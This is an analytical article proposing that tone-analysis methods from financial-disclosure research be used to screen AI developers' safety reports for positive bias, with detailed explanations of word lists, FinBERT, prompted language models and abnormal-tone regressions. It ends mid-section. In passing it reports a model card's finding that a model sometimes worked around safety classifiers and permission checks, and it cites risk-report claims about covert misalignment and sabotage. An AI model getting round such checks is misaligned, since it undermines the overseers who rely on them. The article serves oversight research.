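# Using tone analysis from financial disclosure research to audit positive bias in AI developers' safety reports

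## Annual filings and AI safety reports as self-written documents

Tone analysis measures how positive or negative a text sounds, usually by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total word count. Accounting and finance researchers have applied it to company filings for about two decades. Much of their work is on whether companies that sound more positive than their figures warrant will soon report bad news. AI developers now publish long reports on the safety of their own models, and outside reviewers have complained that some of these reports make a model look safer than the evidence does. Tone analysis might help to check them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied the complete method to a large set of safety reports, so the case for it rests on results from finance and a few studies of AI companies' texts.

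### What a listed company publishes

Most companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must write an annual report, Form 10-K, and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify that the filing is accurate and complete. The SEC decides which topics a 10-K must cover but does not vouch for what the company writes about them. SEC staff must review every company's financial statements at least once every three years, and they send comments where a disclosure looks deficient or unclear. Investors, lenders, analysts and journalists read the filings, which are available to anyone on the SEC's public database.

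The parts of a 10-K get very different amounts of checking. Item 8 holds the financial statements. An independent accountant audits these and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under standard accounting rules. Item 7 is "Management's Discussion and Analysis", or MD&A, where managers explain the year's results, the trends they know of and the accounting judgements they made. The SEC describes this as the place where management can "tell its story in its own words", and the accountant's opinion does not extend to it. This is why the MD&A suits tone researchers so well: managers choose the prose, and somebody else has checked the figures that the prose is about. (Item 1A, the list of risk factors, is a different sort of text. It dwells on what could go wrong rather than on what the company is doing about it, so it sounds gloomy by design.)

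Companies announce their results before filing the 10-K, in an earnings press release after each quarter. Executives, investor-relations staff and lawyers draft the release and choose its headline, order and most of its wording, and no accountant has to audit it. The company submits it to the SEC on Form 8-K, which covers significant events between periodic reports and is usually due within four business days of the event. A conference call usually follows the release within hours. Executives read a prepared script and then take questions from financial analysts, so the second half of the call is less rehearsed than anything else a listed company regularly produces.

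### What an AI developer publishes

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model release, covering the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside groups ran some others. One of these groups was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

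The card combines figures and prose, much as a 10-K does. In one passage, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught "rare cases" of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. It says these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and it interprets them as the model trying to finish the user's task, with no goal of its own. Outside readers cannot check the number or the interpretation because they have no access to the logs.

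*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on private test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices across the industry, and thought the June card gave too little prominence to some safety regressions. That card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, opens with a list of corrections made two days after publication, most of them small, such as the wrong model name on some figures.

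OpenAI publishes system cards too. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites the one for GPT-5 and notes that OpenAI's cards include assessments by the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research. It says that Google favours model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues developed at Google in the late 2010s, are older and usually shorter than system cards. They explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly.

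The amount of safety information in a model card depends heavily on who wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Many of the safety passages were general disclaimers that didn't describe any tests. Cards from the same developer tended to use similar wording, and a model's popularity barely predicted how thorough its card was.

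A safety framework underlies the cards. It is the policy in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it intends to take once a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July as the ninth version in under three years. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them. A framework consists mostly of plans and commitments, so test results can contradict less of it.

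The same policy commits Anthropic to a periodic risk report every three to six months. A system card deals with one release; a risk report covers all of the company's models at once and gives an overall judgement of the danger they pose. Anthropic sets out the procedure in some detail:

- Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it.
- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval, then pass the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.
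- The public gets a version with some passages removed. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists.
- Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are significant. Anthropic's own leadership or the Trust judges whether they are.

The Trust can also ask for an outside review. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR still reviewed two sections of that report, and it had already reviewed the trial run, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published in 2025 as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

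Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is written more as an argument for a position than as a table of results. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) consists largely of numbered claims, many with a stated likelihood, such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that the models are better at covert action than Anthropic believes.

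The term "safety report" covers system cards, model cards and risk reports. Their readers include customers, policymakers, insurers, safety researchers and a few outsiders, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through Anthropic's cards section by section. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company's judgement on biological weapons in the November card and rejected its judgement on automated research.

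A developer's launch announcement is separate from its safety report and more closely resembles an earnings press release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the models' achievements, then turns to speed and price. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Listed companies must file annual reports with the SEC, so Anthropic will soon be writing these as well as safety reports.

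### Four things that can be wrong with a self-written report

Managers know more about their company than shareholders do, and they gain when shareholders think well of it. A developer likewise knows more about its model than any customer or regulator, and a reputation for safety helps it sell the model and reassure regulators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders therefore cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other situations, or whether the company "softened or withheld" bad findings.

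Self-written documents can go wrong in at least four different ways, which the word "spin" does not distinguish. In an invented example, a new model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests, and its predecessor refused 96.

- **Slant.** The summary states that the model "refuses the great majority of harmful requests", and the drop from 96 appears only in an appendix. Every sentence is true, yet the overall picture is better than the evidence. The word implies nothing about motive, since careless editing could produce the same page. (Slant can also run against the model, if a summary dwells on ten failures that were all trivial.)
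- **Strategic optimism.** The first draft opened with the drop. A manager had it moved to the appendix because a large customer was about to sign.
- **Honest overconfidence.** The safety team assumes that the grading software misread most of the ten failures, never checks, and calls the model "highly robust". They believe it, and they are wrong.
- **False statement.** The report gives the new model's score as 96.

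Strategic optimism and honest overconfidence can both slant a document, and they can produce identical wording. They differ in what the writers knew and wanted. A false statement may not affect the tone at all. For example, falsely reporting a score of "90 out of 100" as "96 out of 100" doesn't make the wording any more positive.

### Screening and audit

Checking can refer to two quite different tasks, screening and auditing. Screening uses a low-effort measure to choose which documents deserve close attention. Auditing compares a report's claims with the evidence and reaches a conclusion about each claim.

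A tone score can help reviewers choose which safety reports to read even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 10 of 200 reports are badly slanted, and the score flags 40 reports, including 8 of those 10. A reviewer who reads only the flagged reports does a fifth of the reading and can still find most of the badly slanted ones. One in five flagged reports is badly slanted, compared with one in twenty overall. But treating the score as a final judgment would mislabel 32 reports as badly slanted and miss two that are.

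Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they divide it into four levels. An auditor at the lower levels still relies heavily on what the company supplies, while an auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting drew on different amounts of company information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, Anthropic also supplied extensive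 non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit likewise assesses claims individually, and can reach different conclusions about claims in the same section.

### The argument in four premises

The case for pointing tone analysis at safety reports can be put as four premises, each of which leans on the ones before it.

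1. **Tone can be measured reliably.** Different competent ways of scoring a document should roughly agree, and a higher score should go with text that an informed reader would also call more positive.
2. **The part of tone that the facts do not justify can be isolated.** A company with a record year has every right to sound pleased. Researchers therefore predict a document's tone from its fundamentals, meaning the measured facts it describes, such as earnings for a company or test results for a model. The prediction is the expected tone. Subtracting it from the actual tone leaves the abnormal tone.
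3. **That part tracks strategic optimism and later bad news.** There are two claims in this one. Abnormal tone should be higher when writers gain from a favourable impression, and it should tend to come before events that show the impression to have been wrong, such as a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.
4. **Premises 1 to 3 still hold when the document is a safety report.** Everything known about the first three comes from companies writing about money. The fourth requires that the words keep their meaning in the new setting, that test results can stand in for earnings, and that something plays the part of the restatement.

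The premises can fail separately. The first three could all hold for 10-Ks, and the method could still fail on a system card. How much has to hold also depends on how the method is used. For screening, the third premise only has to be true on average over many documents, since a reviewer will read the flagged ones anyway. To audit by tone alone, it would have to be true of the particular report being audited.

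## Tone and how it is measured

The first of the four premises was that researchers can measure tone reliably. They mainly do this by counting words from a fixed list, training a program on sentences that people have labelled, or asking a language model for a score. How closely the scores from these methods agree depends a good deal on the texts.

### Counting words

The oldest method needs only a word list and a short program. It has four steps.

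1. Clean the text. The program strips out formatting, tables and standard legal exhibits, then splits the rest into words.
2. Count the words that are on the positive list and the words that are on the negative list.
3. Check for negation. If "not" or a similar word comes just before a positive word, the positive word doesn't count.
4. Subtract the negative count from the positive count and divide by the total number of words, which puts long and short documents on the same scale.

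This invented passage has 20 words: "Revenue improved in the first half. The company did not achieve its annual target and recorded a loss on litigation." "Improved" and "achieve" are positive, and "loss" and "litigation" are negative, so the tone would be zero without step 3. Step 3 removes the negated "achieve" from the positive count, which makes the tone (1 − 2) / 20, or −5%.

Cleaning the text is harder than one might expect. Loughran and McDonald (2016) point out in *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* that if a program treats "best" as positive and leaves company names in, it will count every mention of the retailer Best Buy as positive. If it treats "may" as uncertain and ignores capital letters, it will also count the month of May, so measured uncertainty will vary with the calendar. Potomac Electric Power formatted all the paragraphs of a 2004 filing as tables, so a program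 that deletes tables would delete the prose as well. Such errors are not purely random, because messy formatting is more common in some years and among companies of some sizes.

### A word list for finance

Finance researchers at first took their negative words from a Harvard dictionary built for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested whether that dictionary suited company filings, using 50,115 annual reports (10-Ks) that 8,341 companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the Harvard list's negative counts came from words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice" (in a 10-K, nearly always part of "vice-president").

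Words like "tax" appear in almost every filing and mostly add noise. Others are worse, because they identify an industry. "Mine" alone made up over a quarter of the Harvard negative count in the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" does something similar to drug companies and "crude" to oil companies. A researcher who thinks these companies are pessimistic has really found out what they sell. (Finance lists could misfire in the same way on safety reports, whose whole subject is harm and failure.)

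To build their own lists, Loughran and McDonald went through every word that occurred in at least 5% of the 10-Ks and judged its most likely meaning in a financial document. They then added other forms of the same words.

| List | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,337 | loss, litigation, restated, misconduct |
| Positive | 353 | achieve, efficient, improve, profitable |
| Uncertain | 285 | approximate, contingency, fluctuate |
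| Litigious | 731 | claimant, deposition, testimony |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly |

The modal lists contain words that express stronger or weaker confidence. Some words are on several lists. Fewer than half of the words on the new negative list were on the Harvard list. Long lists were preferred to short ones partly because managers would find it harder to avoid the words on them.

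By these lists, 0.75% of the words in an average 10-K are positive and 1.39% are negative. The average tone is therefore −0.64%, based on about two words in every hundred.

Other word lists exist, and the choice of list can change a result. The 2016 survey by Loughran and McDonald describes a study that measured managers' optimism in earnings calls. Optimism was associated with better later performance when measured with the Loughran-McDonald lists or a shorter financial list by Elaine Henry, but not with the lists in Diction, a commercial program not designed for financial text. A weakness of Henry's list is that it has only 85 negative words, which don't include "loss".

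### Giving rare words more weight

A handful of words dominate any count. In the 2011 sample, "loss" and "losses" supplied 15% of all the negative words on the finance list. "Loss" appeared 1.79 million times and "aggravates" ten times, and Loughran and McDonald thought it unlikely that "loss" mattered 179,000 times as much. They therefore tried a weighting scheme from search-engine research called tf.idf, short for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". The weight of a word in a document is

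w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, and a is the average number of times each word in the document appears. N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of them that contain the word. The logarithms are natural. A word that doesn't appear in the document gets a weight of zero.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 reports. The word "loss" appears in 900 of them and "misconduct" in 50. In one report, "loss" appears 20 times, "misconduct" appears once, and the average word appears 5 times.

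- For "loss", the first part is (1 + log 20) / (1 + log 5) = 4.00 / 2.61 = 1.53. The second is log(1,000 / 900) = 0.105. The weight is 0.16.
- For "misconduct", the first part is 1 / 2.61 = 0.38 and the second is log(1,000 / 50) = 3.00. The weight is 1.15.

One use of "misconduct" now counts about seven times as much as twenty uses of "loss". The report's negative score is the sum of these weights over every negative word in it.

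### The test against share prices

If tone carries information, companies that file gloomier 10-Ks should have lower share returns just after filing. Loughran and McDonald measured each company's return from the filing date to three days later and subtracted the market's return. They then estimated how this difference varied with the amount of negative language, controlling for company size, industry, past returns and several other characteristics. The table gives their t-statistics, each of which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about −2 would rarely arise by chance.

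| Negative list | Simple proportions | tf.idf weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | −1.35 | −3.16 |
| Finance | −2.64 | −3.11 |

When tone is measured as the share of a filing's words that appear on a list, only the finance list works, not the Harvard list. Weighting the words removes almost all of this difference because it reduces the influence of words like "tax" that appear in nearly every filing. Loughran and McDonald still recommended the finance list, since rarer Harvard words such as "mine" could reflect a company's industry instead of its tone.

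The effect is small. R-squared, the share of the variation in returns that the regression explains, was between 2.44% and 2.64%, including the contribution of company size and the other variables. The coefficients imply that when negative words took up an extra 0.55% of a filing (one standard deviation), the four-day return was about 0.11 percentage points lower, compared with a standard deviation in those returns of 6.82 points. Buying the shares of companies with few negative words and betting against those with many earned no reliable profit over the following year.

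The MD&A was no better a source than the full filing. The finance list's t-statistic for that section alone was −0.68 with simple proportions and −1.96 with weights. The sample was smaller, though, and skewed towards smaller companies, because many large ones put their MD&A in a separate exhibit.

Loughran and McDonald also found that companies whose 10-Ks had more negative words later reported better earnings, relative to analysts' forecasts, than other companies did. Earlier research on news stories had found the opposite. Loughran and McDonald suggest that managers may be using gloomy language to lower expectations, which journalists have no reason to do. The same word count can therefore mean different things depending on who wrote the text. They also tried their word lists on companies that were accused of fraud or admitted weak accounting controls, and the results depended heavily on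 how the words were weighted.

### Why positive words work poorly

Companies often describe bad news with negated positive words, such as "did not benefit", but seldom describe good news with negated negative words, such as "not downgraded". Loughran and McDonald therefore check for negation only before positive words, looking for "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" among the three preceding words.

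Checking for words like "not" near a positive word catches "did not benefit" but misses "failed to achieve" and "less profitable than we had hoped". Negative words are harder to cancel out. The researchers give the example of a person "whose felony conviction was overturned", which is good news, but the word "felony" still leaves a bad impression. They included a positive list more for symmetry than because they expected it to work.

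When measured as simple proportions, positive words had no clear relation to filing returns (t = −1.18). When weighted, they had a significant relation, but it was the opposite of what would be expected, since more positive words went with lower returns (t = −2.27). Combining the positive and negative word lists into one score never did better than using negative words alone.

Word counts are better at detecting missing bad news than added praise, which is a problem for anyone looking for excessive optimism. Removing the word "failure" from a report will noticeably raise its score, but a report with a little added self-praise may be hard to tell from one that describes disappointing results in polite, hedged language.

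### Programs trained on labelled sentences

Instead of choosing words by hand, researchers can label some sentences by hand and have a program learn which words go with each label. Feng Li, an accounting researcher, did this with a method called naive Bayes. The program counts how often each word occurs in sentences labelled positive and in sentences labelled negative. For a new sentence, it multiplies together its words' rates under each label and picks the label with the higher product.

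Suppose "benefit" makes up 4 in every 1,000 words of the positive sentences and 2 in every 1,000 of the negative ones, while "not" makes up 5 in the positive and 15 in the negative. For a sentence with both words, multiplying the rates gives 4 × 5 = 20 for positive and 2 × 15 = 30 for negative. If the two labels are equally common overall, the sentence has a 60% chance of being negative. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent and ignores their order. It labels "did not benefit" negative only because "not" is more common in negative sentences.

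Li (2010), in *The Information Content of Forward‐Looking Statements in Corporate Filings*, applied it to what companies said about the future in their MD&As. A more positive tone was associated with higher future earnings, even after controlling for other predictors of earnings. When Li scored MD&As with the Harvard and Diction lists instead, tone showed no such relation to future earnings.

Later programs take account of word order. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) describes a neural network that measures tone in 10-Ks. Its developers used 220 million sentences to train a model of how words relate to each other, then labelled 8,000 sentences by hand to teach it to recognize tone. They report 90% accuracy.

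FinBERT is a newer kind of tool, built on BERT, a neural network that interprets each word in the context of the whole sentence. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study, shows why context matters by comparing "the contraction is deepening" with "the contraction is easing". A word count registers one negative word, "contraction", in each, but FinBERT can tell them apart. It estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, neutral or negative, and researchers usually score a document by comparing the shares of positive and negative sentences.

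At least two models are called FinBERT. The one the ECB used had its final training on the Financial PhraseBank, about 4,800 sentences of financial news that people had labelled. Allen Huang, Hui Wang and Yi Yang developed another. They report in their abstract, reprinted in HKUST's *Congratulations to Prof. Allen HUANG for the paper at Contemporary Accounting Research* (2023), that their model did much better than the Loughran-McDonald lists, naive Bayes and several other methods on labelled sentences from analysts' reports.

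### How accurate the methods are on single sentences

*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and general language models on the same 2,264 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, all of which had been given the same label by every human labeller. The language models had no special training, only an instruction to label the text positive, neutral or negative.

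| Method | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald | Word list | 64.3% |
| FinBERT-Tone (Huang, Wang and Yang's) | Trained classifier | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Open language model | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Commercial language model | 93.6% |
| FinBERT (the ECB's) | Trained classifier | 97.2% |

FinBERT's 97.2% overstates its accuracy because it was trained on this collection. The differences between FinBERT-Tone and Qwen, and between Qwen and Claude, are not statistically significant. About 61% of the sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score nearly as well as the word list, which scored 64.3%.

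Still, single sentences are a hard test for a word list because many contain no listed word, whereas in a 20,000-word filing some of the errors cancel out. The benchmark also leaves out sentences that people disagreed about, and a carefully drafted report is likely to contain many of those.

Bisharat and Hean then scored 221 earnings press releases from 15 large American companies. Several methods gave higher scores when earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts. None of the methods, including Claude, produced scores that were significantly related to the next day's share return, so reading sentences more accurately did not help predict prices. The scores followed earnings most closely when the surprise was very good or very bad. The link was much weaker for results in between, where a reviewer would most want help.

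### Asking a language model

A prompted language model needs only an instruction, with no word list or labelled sentences, but the wording of that instruction matters. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) asked three models to label tweets for "sentiment", for emotion, and for opinion about a politician. The "sentiment" labels mostly matched the emotion labels. Asking for sentiment to measure opinion would have given the right label about two-thirds of the time at best. Naming the exact quality improved the results, even when that quality was emotion. The models are old now, but better models don't remove the ambiguity in the word "sentiment".

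Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested whether the choice of model affects the results. They gave seven models from seven companies the same instructions and the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls from 2024. The models ranked the calls very similarly on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). They differed widely on other qualities. The average correlation across thirteen measures was 0.52, and for a company's integrity it was only 0.32, so tone seems to be one of the easier qualities to measure with a model.

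However, the models' average sentiment score had a correlation of just 0.29 with tone from the Loughran-McDonald lists. Higher sentiment scores from all seven models were associated with higher share returns around the call, while list-based tone had no significant relation to those returns. Bisharat and Hean's null result may differ because they had about a ninth as many documents and looked only at the day after the announcement, while Boustanifar and Mansouri included the day of the call. Their result means that a finding based on one measure may not hold for the other. It doesn't prove the models right and the list wrong, and they don't claim it does.

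Models were bad at arithmetic. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked them to count specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. Agreement on this task, which should have been the easiest, was the lowest of all at 0.23. Some models put the length at a tenth of the true figure, and one put it at more than twice. When the researchers substituted the real word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. Newer models from OpenAI and Google, released by September 2026, count better but still agree only moderately on this measure (0.61). It is safer to have a model judge sentences and an ordinary program do the counting. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide either, since they agreed no better on judgments where they reported high confidence.

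### Three methods on the same reports

The ECB study by Fell and colleagues is useful here because it used all three methods on one set of documents that an institution had written about its own field. These were the 43 issues of the bank's *Financial Stability Review* from 2004 to 2025. The word list was one that researchers at the US Federal Reserve had made for such reports, with 96 positive and 295 negative terms. The second method was FinBERT. For the third, the ECB staff gave a GPT model a series of questions about each sentence:

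1. Does the sentence express a judgement about financial stability? If not, leave it out.
2. Is it about the past, the future or both?
3. Does it imply that risk is rising, falling or neither?

The scores moved together over the two decades. The correlation was 0.84 between the word list and FinBERT, 0.82 between the word list and GPT, and 0.73 between FinBERT and GPT. (The ECB subtracts positive from negative, so a high score is a gloomy one.)

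The word list and FinBERT measure how the language sounds, while the GPT score measures which way the writers think risk is going. The GPT score covers only the sentences that express a judgement, which are about half of the total. For example, most of the striking words in the invented sentence "Losses on bad loans have fallen and no longer threaten the weaker banks" are negative, but the GPT instructions call for a positive label because the sentence reports that risk has gone down.

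The GPT score was generally more negative than the other two, peaked more sharply in crises, and indicated more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. FinBERT rated most of the text as close to neutral. Fell and colleagues attribute this to its training on news stories, whose language is more emotional than a central bank's. They don't present the GPT score as the most accurate, because they had no full set of human judgements to check it against.

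The word list agreed much more closely with GPT here, at 0.82, than the 0.29 Boustanifar and Mansouri found, probably partly because the two studies made different comparisons. The ECB followed one publication through several crises, and any reasonable measure will rate its 2008 issues as gloomier than its 2005 issues. Boustanifar and Mansouri compared hundreds of companies within a single year, when the differences were subtler. Comparing AI developers' safety reports with one another would be more like the second case, so the ECB's high correlations are limited evidence that the two methods would agree there.

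Fell and colleagues also propose that, while a review is being drafted, editors could compare the tone of each chapter with the risk ranking the bank's analysts had agreed on. If a chapter became more reassuring but the analysis hadn't changed, someone would look into it.

### Getting the same score twice

A word list gives the same text the same score every time, provided that everyone uses the same edition. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) records the year in which each word joined or left a list, which makes differences between editions easy to check. It has also gained a seventh category, for words about constraints. But according to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, the Loughran-McDonald negative words have become less negative over time in annual reports. An unchanged list may therefore overstate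 how negative recent filings are compared with old ones.

Language models change much faster. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) cites research in which GPT-3.5 leaned towards positive labels and GPT-4 towards neutral or negative ones. If a researcher had scored one year's reports with the older model and the next year's with the newer, the reports would have seemed to become more negative even if the wording had stayed the same. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the newer OpenAI and Google models still agree closely with each other on sentiment, at 0.92 compared with 0.91 before. But agreement between different companies' models doesn't establish that a new model's scores match those of its predecessor.

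Researchers may not notice when a model changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, notes that vendors can switch the model behind some model names at any time. As a safeguard, every model marked the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. Partway through, one model, Sonnet 4, refused all 12 because its provider had restricted access to it.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their answers are. Researchers usually set it to zero, but *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 family accepts only a temperature of 1. The study used a model to invent economic crises, then repeated the run exactly. Only 54% of the individual growth figures were identical, but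 the averages hardly changed, at −2.635% in one run and −2.642% in the other. Scoring tone is quite a different task, but if the same holds there, an average over many reports will be much more repeatable than the score of any single sentence, which is a drawback for a reviewer who wants to quote that sentence.

The simplest protection is to rescore all the documents whenever the model changes, so that no comparison mixes versions. Another is to use an open model and keep a copy. On Bisharat and Hean's benchmark, Qwen 2.5, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, was about as accurate as Claude.

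## Abnormal tone as a measure of unjustified optimism

The second premise was that researchers can isolate the part of a document's tone that the facts don't justify. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, published a method for this that later studies have copied. They concluded that companies use unusually positive language to mislead investors. Other researchers have found that positive language is mostly truthful, and the disagreement is unresolved.

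### Predicting how a press release should sound

Huang and colleagues collected annual earnings press releases from two newswires for the years 1997 to 2007. They read every headline to confirm that the release was about earnings, and they dropped companies whose shares cost less than a dollar. That left 14,475 releases, or about 1,300 a year. They chose press releases over 10-Ks because companies can word them more freely, and because share prices react more to earnings announcements than to almost any other regular event.

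They scored each release with the Loughran-McDonald word lists, counting a positive word as negative if "not" or a similar word came just before it. The average tone was +0.43%, compared with the −0.64% that Loughran and McDonald found in 10-Ks.

The next step was a regression, which finds the weights that let a set of known quantities predict another quantity as closely as possible. Here the known quantities were 13 facts about the company:

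TONE = a + b₀ EARN + b₁ RET + b₂ SIZE + b₃ BTM + b₄ STD_RET + b₅ STD_EARN + b₆ AGE + b₇ BUSSEG + b₈ GEOSEG + b₉ LOSS + b₁₀ ΔEARN + b₁₁ AFE + b₁₂ AF + e

Here a is a constant and each b is a weight. The terms on the right other than e add up to the expected tone, and e is the residual, or abnormal tone.

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Performance | Earnings (EARN); whether the company made a loss (LOSS); change in earnings since last year (ΔEARN); earnings compared with analysts' forecasts (AFE) |
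| Growth and prospects | Share return over the year (RET); accounting value compared with market value (BTM); analysts' forecast of next year's earnings (AF) |
| Risk | Variability of share returns (STD_RET) and of earnings (STD_EARN) |
| Size, age and complexity | Market value (SIZE); years since the shares were first listed (AGE); number of business lines (BUSSEG) and of geographic regions (GEOSEG) |

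The performance group includes three comparisons because managers usually describe a year against some benchmark, such as last year's profit or the analysts' forecast. The growth group is included because share prices reflect expectations about future results, which accounts of past results don't capture. If investors already expect a good year, a hopeful release about it only repeats public knowledge, and the model should count that tone as expected. Risk and complexity affect how much a company has to explain, and a young company may write differently from an old one.

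Huang and colleagues deliberately left share issues and acquisitions out of their tone model, though an earlier model by Feng Li had included them. If they had kept them, any extra positive tone before a share issue would have counted as expected and would not have shown up in the residual.

Abnormal tone is the residual from a regression run separately for each year. Because the regression includes a constant, its residuals average zero, so abnormal tone can only show that a company sounded more positive than similar companies that year. If every company exaggerated by the same amount, the constant would absorb the exaggeration. The same would happen with safety reports if all AI developers exaggerated to the same degree.

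### A worked example

Suppose a release has 1,000 words, of which 15 are positive and 5 are negative. Its tone is (15 − 5) / 1,000 = 0.010. Suppose also that its expected tone is 0.0043, the average for the whole sample. Its abnormal tone is then 0.010 − 0.0043 = 0.0057.

The standard deviation of abnormal tone in the sample was 0.0068, so this release is 0.0057 / 0.0068 = 0.84 standard deviations more positive than expected. One standard deviation is about seven words in a thousand, so a writer could move a thousand-word release that far by replacing three or four negative words with positive ones.

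A company with stronger results would have a higher expected tone, and the same wording would leave a smaller residual.

### Later earnings and cash flow

Huang and colleagues then tested whether abnormal tone predicted how the company would do over the next three years. They controlled for current earnings, size, risk and several other characteristics. They also controlled for discretionary accruals, a standard estimate of how far managers have massaged the profit figure itself. (Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for, and managers have some say in how large they are.)

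The table gives the change that went with one standard deviation more abnormal tone, as a percentage of the company's assets.

| Years after the release | Earnings | t-statistic | Operating cash flow | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.20% | −2.42 | −0.24% | −3.16 |
| Two | −0.27% | −1.68 | −0.42% | −2.74 |
| Three | −0.41% | −1.69 | −0.39% | −1.92 |

All six figures are negative. The cash-flow results are statistically stronger than the earnings results, which are significant at the 5% level only in the first year. The median company earned 3.79% of its assets, so a drop of 0.41% of assets is about a ninth of a typical year's profit.

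For any single company, though, the prediction is close to useless. If the company in the worked example has $1 billion in assets, the abnormal tone of its release predicts that next year's earnings will be about $1.7 million lower than they would otherwise have been. But even with all its controls, the regression has a typical error of about 13% of assets, or $130 million. The effect of tone can be detected only in an average over thousands of releases.

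### Targets, share issues and acquisitions

Lower earnings after a release that was positive in tone don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Motives can't be observed, so Huang and colleagues looked at situations where managers have an unusually strong reason to impress investors.

One case is a company that only just meets an earnings target, for example by beating the analysts' forecast by less than a cent a share. The company may have stretched to get there, and its managers would want the result to look convincing. A one-standard-deviation increase in abnormal tone was associated with 7.3% higher odds that a company had only just met the forecast, and 9.2% higher odds that it had only just matched the previous year's earnings.

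A company gains from a high share price when it plans a large sale of new shares, because the sale brings in more money, or when it plans to pay for an acquisition with its own shares. One standard deviation more abnormal tone raised the odds of a large share issue in the following year by about 9% and of a large acquisition by about 10%. About 11.4% of the companies made a large acquisition, so 10% higher odds would raise that share to only roughly 12.3%. The share-issue result was significant only at the 10% level, although it became stronger when Huang and colleagues counted only issues within about six months of the release.

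Abnormal tone was also higher at companies that later had to restate their accounts, and lower around large grants of stock options, when executives gain from a low share price.

### Share prices

If investors recognized unjustified optimism, the share price should fall when an unusually positive release comes out, because weaker results tend to follow. Huang and colleagues sorted each year's releases into ten groups by abnormal tone and estimated the difference in returns between the highest and lowest groups, controlling for the earnings news and other factors.

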